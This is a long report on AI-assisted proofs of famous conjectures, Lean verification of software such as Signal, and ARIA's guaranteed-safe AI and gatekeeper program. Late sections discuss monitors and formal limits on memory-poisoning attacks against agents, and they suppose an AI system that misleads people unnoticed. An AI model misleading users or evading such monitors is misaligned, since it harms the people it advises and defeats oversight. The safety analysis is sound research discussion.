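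Aaronson became much more optimistic about a proof that P ≠ NP on November 24, when OpenAI claimed that the best possible exponent for multiplying large matrices is exactly 9/4. The schoolbook method takes about n³ multiplications for two n-by-n matrices, an exponent of 3. Proving that no faster method exists had seemed to him almost as hard as proving P ≠ NP. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026), he writes that a proof of P ≠ NP now feels "not far", though this is an expert's hunch and he gives no date.

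### Shafto's timeline

In his February 2026 talk, Shafto divided AI mathematics into seven "ages". He marked the present as the First Proof age and gave tentative labels to the three after it.

| Age | Shafto's label |
|---|---|
| Machine learning | December 2021 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | January 2024 |
| Erdős problems | December 2025 |
| First Proof | February 2026 |
| Fields Medal | 2026? |
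| Millennium Prize | 2027–2028? |
| Science | What is this? |

The last three rows are based on the assumption that his labels follow the same order as the ages, which is the natural reading. If so, the Riemann proof came nine months after his talk and about six weeks before the start of the period he had guessed.

Other forecasts were much further off. Understanding AI reports that Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 as a possible date for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, had given a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026.

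If Shafto meant the prize itself, his guess could be too early, because a proof that appears in a qualifying publication in 2027 can't win before 2029.

### Were language models enough?

DARPA argued in its solicitation that AI for mathematics needed advances "beyond statistical approaches in current language models", but the main systems behind the 2026 results were language models. In May, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Understanding AI, this was the first time a large language model had settled a somewhat famous problem. Six months later, Claude contributed crucial steps to the Riemann proof.

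But the models had help from people and from Lean. OpenAI ran thousands of systems on Navier–Stokes, and Alpöge chose Claude's direction over about six weeks. Lean caught mistakes that people would have found almost impossible to spot in arguments this long. Anthropic's earlier attempt on the Riemann hypothesis produced a different new result as a by-product. Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, examined the argument while another employee worked with Claude to formalize it.

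DARPA's claim was therefore right if it meant that a language model would need a search procedure and a proof checker, but the results are strong evidence against it if it meant that researchers would have to replace language models with another kind of AI. Much of the gain seems to have come from better models, more computing power and formal checking, all of which companies were already pursuing.

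It is harder to tell how much the models relied on decomposition, the part of the problem DARPA considered most neglected. Alpöge's code consists of 175,187 files averaging 99 lines each, so someone or something divided the argument into small pieces. But a file isn't necessarily a useful lemma, and many of the pieces may be routine. An experiment that removed decomposition but kept the computing power the same, like the one on ProofEvolve, would show how much decomposition contributed.

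Root.cz reports that several of the November results in complexity came from a shared framework based on the geometry of tensors (arrays of numbers that can have more than two dimensions). This is a hint that AI systems are finding reusable ideas. If specialists confirm the report, it would be the best evidence so far for DARPA's hope that general lemmas from one problem will help with the next. It would also mean that commercial systems can do some abstraction without the new methods DARPA asked for.

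### Trust within a day

Mathematicians had good reasons to doubt the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Many people had tried to prove it and failed, Alpöge admitted that parts of his own description might make no sense, and his employer had listed on the stock market the day before. These reasons stopped mattering once outsiders could run the Lean code, as Lean's advocates had promised.

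According to Mint, the Lean and Mathlib communities ran their checkers on an inert export of the proof to guard against hidden code in the original files. Within a day of the release, outsiders were more confident in Alpöge's 17 million lines than they were in Masullo's 940 pages after months of expert reading.

The speed depended on earlier work. Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which the checkers could compare with Alpöge's theorem, and independent programmers had written several kernels.

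Lean also can't settle the questions that made the Navier–Stokes announcements so bitter: who had the idea, whose papers a model had read, and whether a company gave proper credit. A formal proof shows only that a theorem follows from its axioms, so mathematicians rely on one another's honesty about these other questions.

A subtler danger is that people will start to trust the companies instead of the checks. Aaronson now assumes that any proof directly from OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless he hears otherwise. That is a reasonable guess given their recent record, but it would be a poor rule for journals, because the record depends on the companies continuing to publish proofs that outsiders can test.

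### Who understands the Riemann proof?

Nobody understood the formal proof when it appeared, including its author. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called it "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said no human understood it yet. James Maynard, a Fields medalist at Oxford, was "super excited" by the solution but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI.

Maksym Radziwill of New York University was more critical. He told Quanta that Alpöge's four-page note contained "nonsensical statements" and that a proof by Lean code didn't explain why the hypothesis is true. He sees explaining why as the purpose of mathematics. His view is close to DARPA's position that "improved understanding, not mere technical correctness, drives mathematics forward."

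Correctness is worth more than this suggests. Mathematicians had proved many theorems on the condition that the generalized hypothesis was true, and a correct proof removes the condition from all of them at once. In 1976, for example, Gary Miller described a fast test for primes that is certain to work if the generalized hypothesis holds. Anyone can now drop the "if" without knowing what a theta lift is. (The gain in this case is small, because since 2002 mathematicians have had a fast test that needs no such condition.)

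Understanding a proof matters more for theorems that don't yet exist. In a March interview, Tao said that mathematicians value problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between fields. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile told Scientific American that a proof that mathematicians understood would complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics, "something like a Rosetta Stone". Someone has to extract that dictionary from the proof, because a list of theorems that used to depend on the hypothesis doesn't provide it.

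That work has begun. Alpöge says he intends to understand the argument and "write it properly". His note mentioned a machine-written version of more than 250,000 pages, but he later called that figure a joke and apologized for it. He also admitted that his Lean code was "full of garbage obviously".

Others soon produced much shorter versions. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* (2026) reports one of 300,000 lines and another of 76,000, the latter less than half a percent of the original length. The shortest version is only somewhat longer than Gauss's formalization of sphere packing in eight dimensions. Fields medalists were starting to understand the proof by December 2, according to the same article.

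Such a large reduction is useful because it shows that most of the original code was unrelated to the main idea. A specialist looking for that idea has far less code to search. Shorter code isn't always clearer, though, especially when programmers have cut every line they can.

The VP ≠ VNP proofs were easier to read from the start. Each came with a paper, and within a day Aaronson could describe their common outline, which is to compress a calculation and then use diagonalization. Diagonalization is an old technique for constructing an object that differs from every item on a list. For example, a string of digits isn't on a list of strings if its first digit differs from that of the first string, its second digit from that of the second string, and so on. Aaronson could recognize this technique without following every step, which is how experts usually begin to understand a paper.

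DARPA's statement about understanding therefore needs to be qualified. A correct proof can advance mathematics immediately by confirming results that assumed the theorem was true. Mathematicians need understanding to choose new questions and adapt the method, but machines might be able to reuse a method before any person understands it. If they can do this reliably, the number of theorems proved will depend less on human understanding, but a lack of understanding will increasingly limit what people can learn from them.

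### Proof abundance

Tao calls this situation "proof abundance". Brune and van Erven explain that mathematics developed under proof scarcity, when proofs of hard theorems were rare and took great effort. Journals, prizes and doctoral programs rewarded people who could produce them. Tao argues that solving problems was always partly a proxy for deeper goals, such as insight and new concepts. He calls for a "Math 2.0" in which AI strengthens human understanding.

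Brune and van Erven recommend giving more status to people who digest and explain results. A recent algorithms paper by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song shows what that work might look like. The paper gives a faster way to connect all the points in a network at the lowest total cost. They wrote that the main ideas came entirely from AI, a version of OpenAI's Astra. The three researchers verified the argument, then simplified and clarified it.

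Explaining a proof could easily become the slowest part of the process. Alpöge spent about six weeks on the Riemann hypothesis, and the first certification took a day. If specialists need another two years to understand the proof, finding it 100 times faster would have shortened the whole project by only about 5 percent.

Some mathematicians deny that an incomprehensible proof is progress. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes Eugenia Cheng, who compared such a proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, a great achievement in helicopter technology but "nothing to do with mountaineering". The analogy works if the purpose of mathematics is to understand why results are true. It works less well for a researcher whose own theorem depended on the Riemann hypothesis, and who mainly needed to know whether the hypothesis was true.

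The Association for Human Mathematics has protested against presenting such work as an advance in mathematics. According to ENTER.CO, other researchers dismissed the protest as an attempt to protect the profession from a new way of doing mathematics. Hannah Fry worries about how universities will justify funding their departments if AI can extend knowledge faster and more cheaply than people can.

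The Defector article, written by a pseudonymous mathematician, raises a different concern. It argues that good conjectures are scarce, and that mathematicians produce new ones through the intuition they gain while struggling with old ones. If companies solve the old problems in bulk, people may lose the experience that helps them find new ones. This is plausible, though explaining a machine's proof could also build intuition, as reading other people's proofs does. The effect will probably depend on whether young mathematicians get time and credit for explaining these proofs.

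### Has industry overtaken the program?

Industry seems to be well ahead at proving theorems. DARPA had scheduled its first evaluation for about September 2026, the month OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result. OpenAI reportedly spent about three times UCLA's entire three-year award on that problem. Understanding AI reported that the company released 706 significant results at once in October. If a university team now built a system that could find and prove lemmas from graduate textbooks, it would meet DARPA's target, but the achievement would not be surprising.

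The comparison isn't entirely fair, because companies can choose to announce only their successes, while the program's evaluators plan to count failures too. A list of solved problems doesn't show how often the same system would fail on ordinary lemmas. DARPA's hypothesis is also that AI will make mathematics as a whole orders of magnitude faster, and a few months of impressive results can't establish that.

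Limited access to the AI systems is another reason for the program to continue. Alpöge used an internal version of Claude, and OpenAI's system for Navier–Stokes wasn't public either. Outsiders could check the Riemann proof because Lean, Mathlib and the independent checkers are open, but they couldn't repeat the process that found it. Axios reports that some leading AI researchers question whether companies should release certain future models, or even use them internally. If companies restrict their best models, universities will need open systems that they can study and modify, even if those systems are weaker. DARPA encourages its teams to release such software.

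Open code won't be enough if the teams spend their money trying to match companies at finding proofs. Informalization looks like a better use of that money. The Riemann proof is a demanding example. It has millions of lines that a machine can check but only a short explanation, and Alpöge acknowledges that parts of the explanation may need correction. Companies are also working on readability, as Claude's paper on Valiant's conjecture shows, so the teams may soon face competition here too.

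They do have an advantage in testing whether an explanation works, because universities have many mathematicians and students who didn't write the proof. Evaluators could give graduate students a machine's explanation with one lemma missing and ask them to supply the lemma. If students with the explanation do much better than students who have only the Lean code, they have learned something about the proof from the system.

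## From proved theorems to verified software and AI

In its solicitation, DARPA briefly mentions that meeting manufacturing, legal, ethical and software requirements will take AI models that can "provably enforce consistency with natural language documentation." Such a model might take the written rule "never send the same payment twice" and prove that a bank's program obeys it. But the program covers only pure mathematics and gives no weight to software verification, so any benefit to software or AI safety will be a by-product. When one bidder asked about proofs concerning compilers, which turn source code into machine instructions, DARPA replied that the program didn't focus on them.

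expMath could have a large effect on software verification, because proving that software works takes much the same tools as proving theorems. In his February 2026 talk, Shafto listed three fields outside mathematics that researchers might formalize: programming, quantum computing and behavioral science, in that order. He described mathematical prose as a possible "declarative programming language", in which people state what they want a program to do and the computer works out how.

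### Proofs about programs

A claim that a program works is usually a claim about every possible input, so it is a theorem. Testing covers only the inputs someone tries, just as checking 4 + 10 and 6 + 28 covers only two sums of even numbers. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a security flaw in Bash, a standard Unix program, that went unnoticed for 25 years.

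*AlgoVeri* (2026), which presents a set of tests for AI-written code, divides a verified program into three parts. The implementation is the code that runs, the specification states what the code must do, and the proof shows that the code meets the specification. Programmers can write all three in Lean because it is both a programming language and a proof assistant. Two other languages, Dafny and Verus, pass much of the proof to an automatic solver, and the programmer adds hints where the solver fails.

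Provers break up proofs about programs into lemmas too. Insertion sort, for example, takes numbers one at a time and puts each in its place in an ordered list. The main lemma is that inserting a number into an ordered list leaves the list ordered. Using this lemma, a prover can show by induction that the output is in order.

Real programs produce thousands of small statements of this kind. In *Signal Shot pre launch*, de Moura describes a new framework for Lean that handles them efficiently. He also points out that every AI system that has solved Olympiad problems with formal proofs used Lean, so companies training models for mathematics are also training them in a language for verifying software.

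### A sorting function that loses the data

Suppose a programmer specifies a sorting function by requiring only that its output be in order. This function meets the specification:

```lean
def badSort (l : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem badSort_ordered (l : List Nat) :
    (badSort l).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) :=
  List.Pairwise.nil
```

The function ignores its input and returns `[]`, the empty list. The theorem states that each number in the output is no larger than any number after it. An empty list has no numbers out of order, so the kernel accepts the proof, but anyone who used the function would lose their data.

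The obvious repairs don't all work. Here is what various specifications would allow if the input were 3, 1, 3:

| Required besides ordered output | A wrong output that passes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The empty list |
| Same length as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| Same numbers, ignoring repeats | 1, 3 |
| Same length and same numbers, ignoring repeats | 1, 1, 3 |
| Each number appears as often as in the input | None |

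The last requirement, which Lean's library calls `Perm`, leaves only one possible output for any list of numbers. But the specification doesn't limit how long the function takes. A function that tried every ordering until it found the sorted one would satisfy it, even though 20 different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings. Sorting bank transactions by date might need another requirement, that transactions from the same day stay in their original order.

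An unfaithful translation of a theorem causes the same kind of failure, but software is usually harder to specify. A mathematician normally starts from a precise statement in a paper, while a programmer may start from a sentence in an email and learn what the customer wanted only after delivering the wrong program. DARPA's legal and ethical requirements would be even harder to specify, because people disagree about what many of them mean.

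### Who writes the specification?

Tests of AI-written verified code give very different results depending on whether the model receives a specification or has to write one. *VERINA* (2025) tests code, specifications and proofs separately on 189 Lean tasks. Proving was the hardest step at that point. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, OpenAI's o3 wrote correct code for 72.6 percent of the tasks and correct specifications for 52.3 percent, but completed the proof for only 4.9 percent.

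Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 specifications, of which 10,868 passed their quality checks, and asked ordinary commercial models to write both the code and the proof. The models usually had five attempts at each task and received the error messages from failed attempts. They succeeded on 27 percent of the tasks in Lean, 44 percent in Verus and 82 percent in Dafny.

These percentages aren't a fair comparison of the languages. About 4,000 of the roughly 6,400 usable Lean tasks came from a collection that had no counterpart in the other two. Dafny's solver also does work that a model has to do itself in Lean. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of their translated specifications and found a handful that a trivial program could satisfy, like the faulty specification for sorting.

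*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter test of 161 problems. A model must write a Lean specification from an English description and prove it equivalent to a hidden one written by a person. It must then write a program and prove that the program meets the hidden specification. In the original evaluation, no system completed more than one problem.

A year later, *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) tested three newer AI agents on the same problems. The agents did far better and also found that 80 of the 161 hidden specifications were arguably wrong. CLEVER's developers reviewed and accepted all of these findings.

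| Test | Specification the code had to meet | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLEVER evaluation, 2025 | Hidden one, which the model also had to match | 1 of 161 |
| Same test, 2026 agents | Hidden one, which the model also had to match | 59 of 161 |
| Problems with sound hidden specifications, 2026 | Hidden one, supplied to the agent | 72 of 78 |
| Problems without other defects, 2026 | The agent's own, if judged valid | 151 of 157 |

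By 2026, the agents could prove almost any short program correct, and the specifications had become the main problem. The last row is less certain than the others because the agents themselves judged whether their specifications were valid. Sosso and colleagues inspected the work of the best agent, Claude Code, but the developers of CLEVER reviewed only the claims about their own benchmark.

Many of the errors in the hidden specifications were small slips in Lean. In 15 problems, someone had written "P and Q" where they meant "if P, then Q". For example, the requirement "if the list isn't empty, the result is its largest number" would become "the list isn't empty, and the result is its largest number", which no program can satisfy when given an empty list. In another 21 problems, the specification was based on a misreading of the English description.

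Proving a program correct often did not reveal these errors. Claude proved programs correct against 34 of the flawed specifications, usually because the error had made the specification easier to meet. Comparing two independently written specifications exposed far more errors. A similar check would be useful for expMath's teams. Two systems could formalize the same lemma separately, and a third could look for differences.

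However, two different specifications can both be reasonable. For 13 problems, the agents' specifications differed from a sound hidden one because the English allowed more than one reading, most often about unusual inputs. Lean can't determine which reading the user intended, so someone has to decide.

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) show that a single success rate can mislead. They rebuilt an earlier system that writes programs in Dafny and ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on a standard set of short programming tasks. Dafny accepted 99.1 percent of the programs, but 94.7 percent of those included no statement of what the result should be. For those programs, Dafny had checked that they were well formed and would finish, but not that they gave the right answers. The system's designers had not asked for such statements in the example they gave the model, so the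 main fault is calling its output "verified" without further explanation.

Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, which requires every program to refer to a separate specification. On two sets of tasks, 11 and 15 percent of the verified programs still failed hidden tests. Wrong tests or errors in translating the programs into Rust could explain some of these failures, but incomplete specifications are the most likely cause. Running a few ordinary tests on verified code is therefore still worthwhile.

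### From short functions to Signal

Most of these tasks involve one short function. *P3* (2026) argues that real software differs because several functions share data and the order of calls matters, so its benchmark draws on 108 open-source libraries. Larger projects in 2026 give a better idea of what AI can do for software that people use.

*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports that AI agents proved about 5,100 theorems about cryptographic code, in 125,000 lines of Lean. The cost varied widely but averaged a few dollars per line of Rust. At $3 a line, verifying 10,000 lines would cost $30,000, which is less than many companies pay for a security audit. The researchers think models do well at this work because Lean gives them clear goals and catches most of their errors.

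Two other projects suggest how much time AI saves. The Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO, 2026) reports that verifying a safety check in Move, a programming language for blockchains, took 27 working days with AI, compared with an estimated five to six months without it. If the estimate is right, AI made the work roughly four or five times faster. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that coding agents ported CompCert, a verified C compiler, to Lean in six weeks. The original took six years, but its creators had to invent the proof that the agents could follow.

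The most ambitious project concerns the encrypted messaging service Signal. On November 10, 2026, Google DeepMind announced that a system called AlphaProof Code had verified the core of Signal's encryption software in four weeks. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), people and AI models wrote the specifications together, and human experts reviewed every one. AI agents then wrote the proofs and picked out about 1 percent of the code for people to examine again.

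The proofs apply to the compiled program, so a compiler bug can't undermine them. *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* (Tom's Hardware) reports that about 1.2 million lines of Lean concern the protocol and another 5.3 million connect it to the machine instructions. To test whether the system could recognize faulty software, the researchers reintroduced two bugs that Signal had already fixed. In both cases, the agents proved that the altered version was insecure.

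This last test is a good way to catch specifications that are too weak, like the one for `badSort`, because a program with a known bug may still satisfy them. Signal's specifications passed this test for two bugs, but they could still miss a third.

Readers also have to trust some of the material behind the proof. Libnanews' *Signal* puts this at about 26,000 lines, which state the security goals and describe how the processor works. That is only 0.4 percent of the total, but still a lot to check for errors. The proof also assumes that the basic cryptographic components work as intended, and it doesn't cover the rest of the Signal app. An attacker who controls someone's phone can read their messages whether or not the encryption is correct.

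Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026) reports that Google declined to say what the project cost, and that the team benefited from the Signal Foundation's earlier proofs about smaller parts of the code. Swarat Chaudhuri of DeepMind said there was "a long distance to go" before the method could cover all software, according to The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption*.

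### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want similar guarantees for AI systems themselves. In a 2024 paper, *Towards guaranteed safe AI*, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a framework with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system will meet the specification if the world model is correct, or at least that the probability of a violation is below some limit.

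A simplified power grid shows how the parts fit together. The frequency of the current has to stay close to a fixed value. Suppose an AI controller halves any deviation every second, while changes in supply and demand add at most 1 unit a second in either direction. If the deviation is now x, its size a second later is at most

|x|/2 + 1.

The safety specification is that the deviation never exceeds 2 units. If |x| is at most 2, then |x|/2 + 1 is also at most 2, so a grid that starts within the limit stays there. Verifying this doesn't require understanding how the controller works, as long as someone can prove that it always halves the deviation.

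Finding such an argument by hand may be hopeless for a real grid controlled by a neural network. Researchers can instead train a second network to propose a certificate, a mathematical object that implies the system is safe and is much easier to check than to find. In the example, the certificate is the range from −2 to 2. As in AI mathematics, a reliable program then checks what the unreliable model proposes.

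Dalrymple put these ideas into practice at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research much as DARPA does. His *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the founding document of a £59 million program, set out a plan to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would check whether other AI systems were safe to use in areas such as transport and energy. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio joined as scientific director. At the time, gatekeepers were purely hypothetical, according to t3n's *Nicht in den Abgrund hineinfahren*, and existing proof methods worked only on fairly small systems.

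By April 2025 nine teams were working on applications. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes one team's plan to coordinate millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and home batteries to support Britain's power grid. Grid operators had avoided the type of AI involved because it lacked safety guarantees.

The program has since changed direction. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that Dalrymple canceled the part that would have developed specialized AI because he expected commercial models to acquire most of the necessary skills soon. Nora Ammann has replaced him as director, and he is now a technical adviser. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, moves the £18 million for specialized AI into open-source tools for writing and checking proofs. It makes cybersecurity the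 first application and schedules the program to finish at the end of 2027.

Commercial models improved faster than ARIA or DARPA had expected, which created a problem for both. ARIA responded by leaving model development to companies and funding the tools around the models.

Ammann also gives a political reason for the change. The original plan was meant to build international agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers, and she thinks such an agreement is less likely to come in time. ARIA now hopes to make society more resilient by hardening its software. This is more modest than guaranteeing that an advanced AI system is safe, but the Signal project shows that it is much closer to what current tools can do.

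### The missing model of the world

Critics of guaranteed safe AI object that most of the world has no agreed formal model. The proof about the power grid depends on the assumption that disturbances add at most 1 unit a second. If a power station fails and adds 3 units, the deviation can rise from 2 to 4. The proof remains valid, but it doesn't apply to the real grid because its assumption is false there.

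A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. The probability of harm is at most

P(harm while the model is right) + P(the model is wrong).

A proof can limit only the first term. Suppose it shows that the chance of harm is one in a million when the model is right, but engineers think there is a 1 percent chance that the model omits something important. The total chance of harm could then be just over 1 percent, and improving the proof would barely reduce it.

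Models of people are much worse than models of power grids. An AI system that gives advice could harm someone by persuading them of something false, and nobody has equations that reliably predict what will persuade whom. Shafto, who is enthusiastic about formalization, said in his talk that behavioral science is "not amenable" to it at present because its theories are too limited, but he thought the field offered the biggest potential gain.

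Ammann's plan contains several replies. One is to start with software, where the problem is smallest because a program is already a formal object. Another is to allow for ignorance within the model. An engineer who doesn't know how likely a disturbance is can still prove the system safe for every disturbance within a certain range. The system can also compare what happens with what the model predicts, and hand control to a simpler backup if the two differ.

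For the power grid, a monitor could detect that the deviation had grown by more than the model allowed and disconnect some customers before equipment failed. That would be an improvement, provided the backup worked in conditions nobody had modeled. A monitor would help less with an AI system that misled people or acted over the internet in many ways at once, because there might be no clear sign that something had gone wrong and no safe state to return to.

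A different reply is to prove something about the software around an AI model, without trying to predict the model. *PerMIT* (2026) does this for AI agents that store information between tasks, information that an attacker could corrupt. Its Lean theorems limit what such an attack can change, whatever strategy the agent follows. But they cover only a single-user version, and the researchers list ten differences between their formal model and the software. Such guarantees can restrict what an agent can do, but they can't establish that it gives good advice.

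Even a perfect model would leave open who writes the safety specification. A specification for the power grid might have to state how many hours of blackout are acceptable and whose power goes off first. Unlike sorting a list, this has no single right answer, and reasonable people will want different specifications. Ammann treats the question of who writes them as a research problem in its own right, and wants ways for the people affected to take part in such decisions.

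### DARPA's other work on guarantees

Other DARPA programs deal more directly with software and AI. Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ), which Shafto also manages, seeks mathematical guarantees about what an AI system can do, so that the military needn't rely only on tests of particular cases. PROVERS (Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems) develops proof tools for software engineers who aren't specialists in verification. Ammann recounts that in an earlier program, HACMS, verified components withstood sustained attacks by friendly hackers on real systems, including a helicopter. But the proofs required so much labor that the method was hard to extend to large systems. Better AI provers from expMath could reduce that labor for PROVERS, but they would help AIQ less, because much of the difficulty there is deciding what to measure.

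### Does skill at proof transfer?

The same tools could also make AI more capable, and possibly more dangerous. Proof checkers are unusually useful for training models because they can grade millions of attempts without human help and leave fewer ways to pass without solving the problem than ordinary tests do. Dalrymple presents the gain in capability as an advantage, telling ARIA that AI companies can use its open-source toolkit to "advance formal reasoning capabilities". DARPA's preference for open software would give companies the same opportunity.

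How worrying this is depends on whether skill at proof carries over to other tasks. Defenders gain a great deal if it carries over only to verifying software, but if it improves planning and research in general, the same training could lead sooner to systems that nobody knows how to control. Understanding AI reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of AI safety, called the Riemann hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" after Alpöge announced his proof. The newsletter says it is equally possible that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

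Evidence that skill at proving theorems transfers from mathematics to software is mixed. In a preliminary experiment, Sosso and colleagues compared several provers on proofs about programs. General agents built on Claude did best, with Harmonic's Aristotle close behind. Aristotle had become known for solving Olympiad problems, so its skill seems to carry over to programs. But models trained specifically to write whole mathematical proofs did much worse, perhaps because they were smaller or couldn't revise their work as easily.

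General progress has made models better at proof. Bursuc and colleagues report that the best score by an ordinary model on a set of Dafny proofs rose from 68 to 96 percent in about a year. This rise doesn't show that practice at proof improves anything else, since companies train the same models on code, science and conversation and seldom reveal how much each contributes.

A controlled experiment would be more informative. Researchers could train one copy of a model on formal proofs and another on an equal amount of other material, then compare them on tasks such as planning a project or finding security flaws. University teams could afford to do this with small models, though the result might not hold for the largest ones. If the copy trained on proofs did better only at proofs and programs, DARPA and ARIA would have less reason to worry about releasing their tools. If it also became better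 at finding security flaws, they would need to consider how quickly defenders could start using the same tools.
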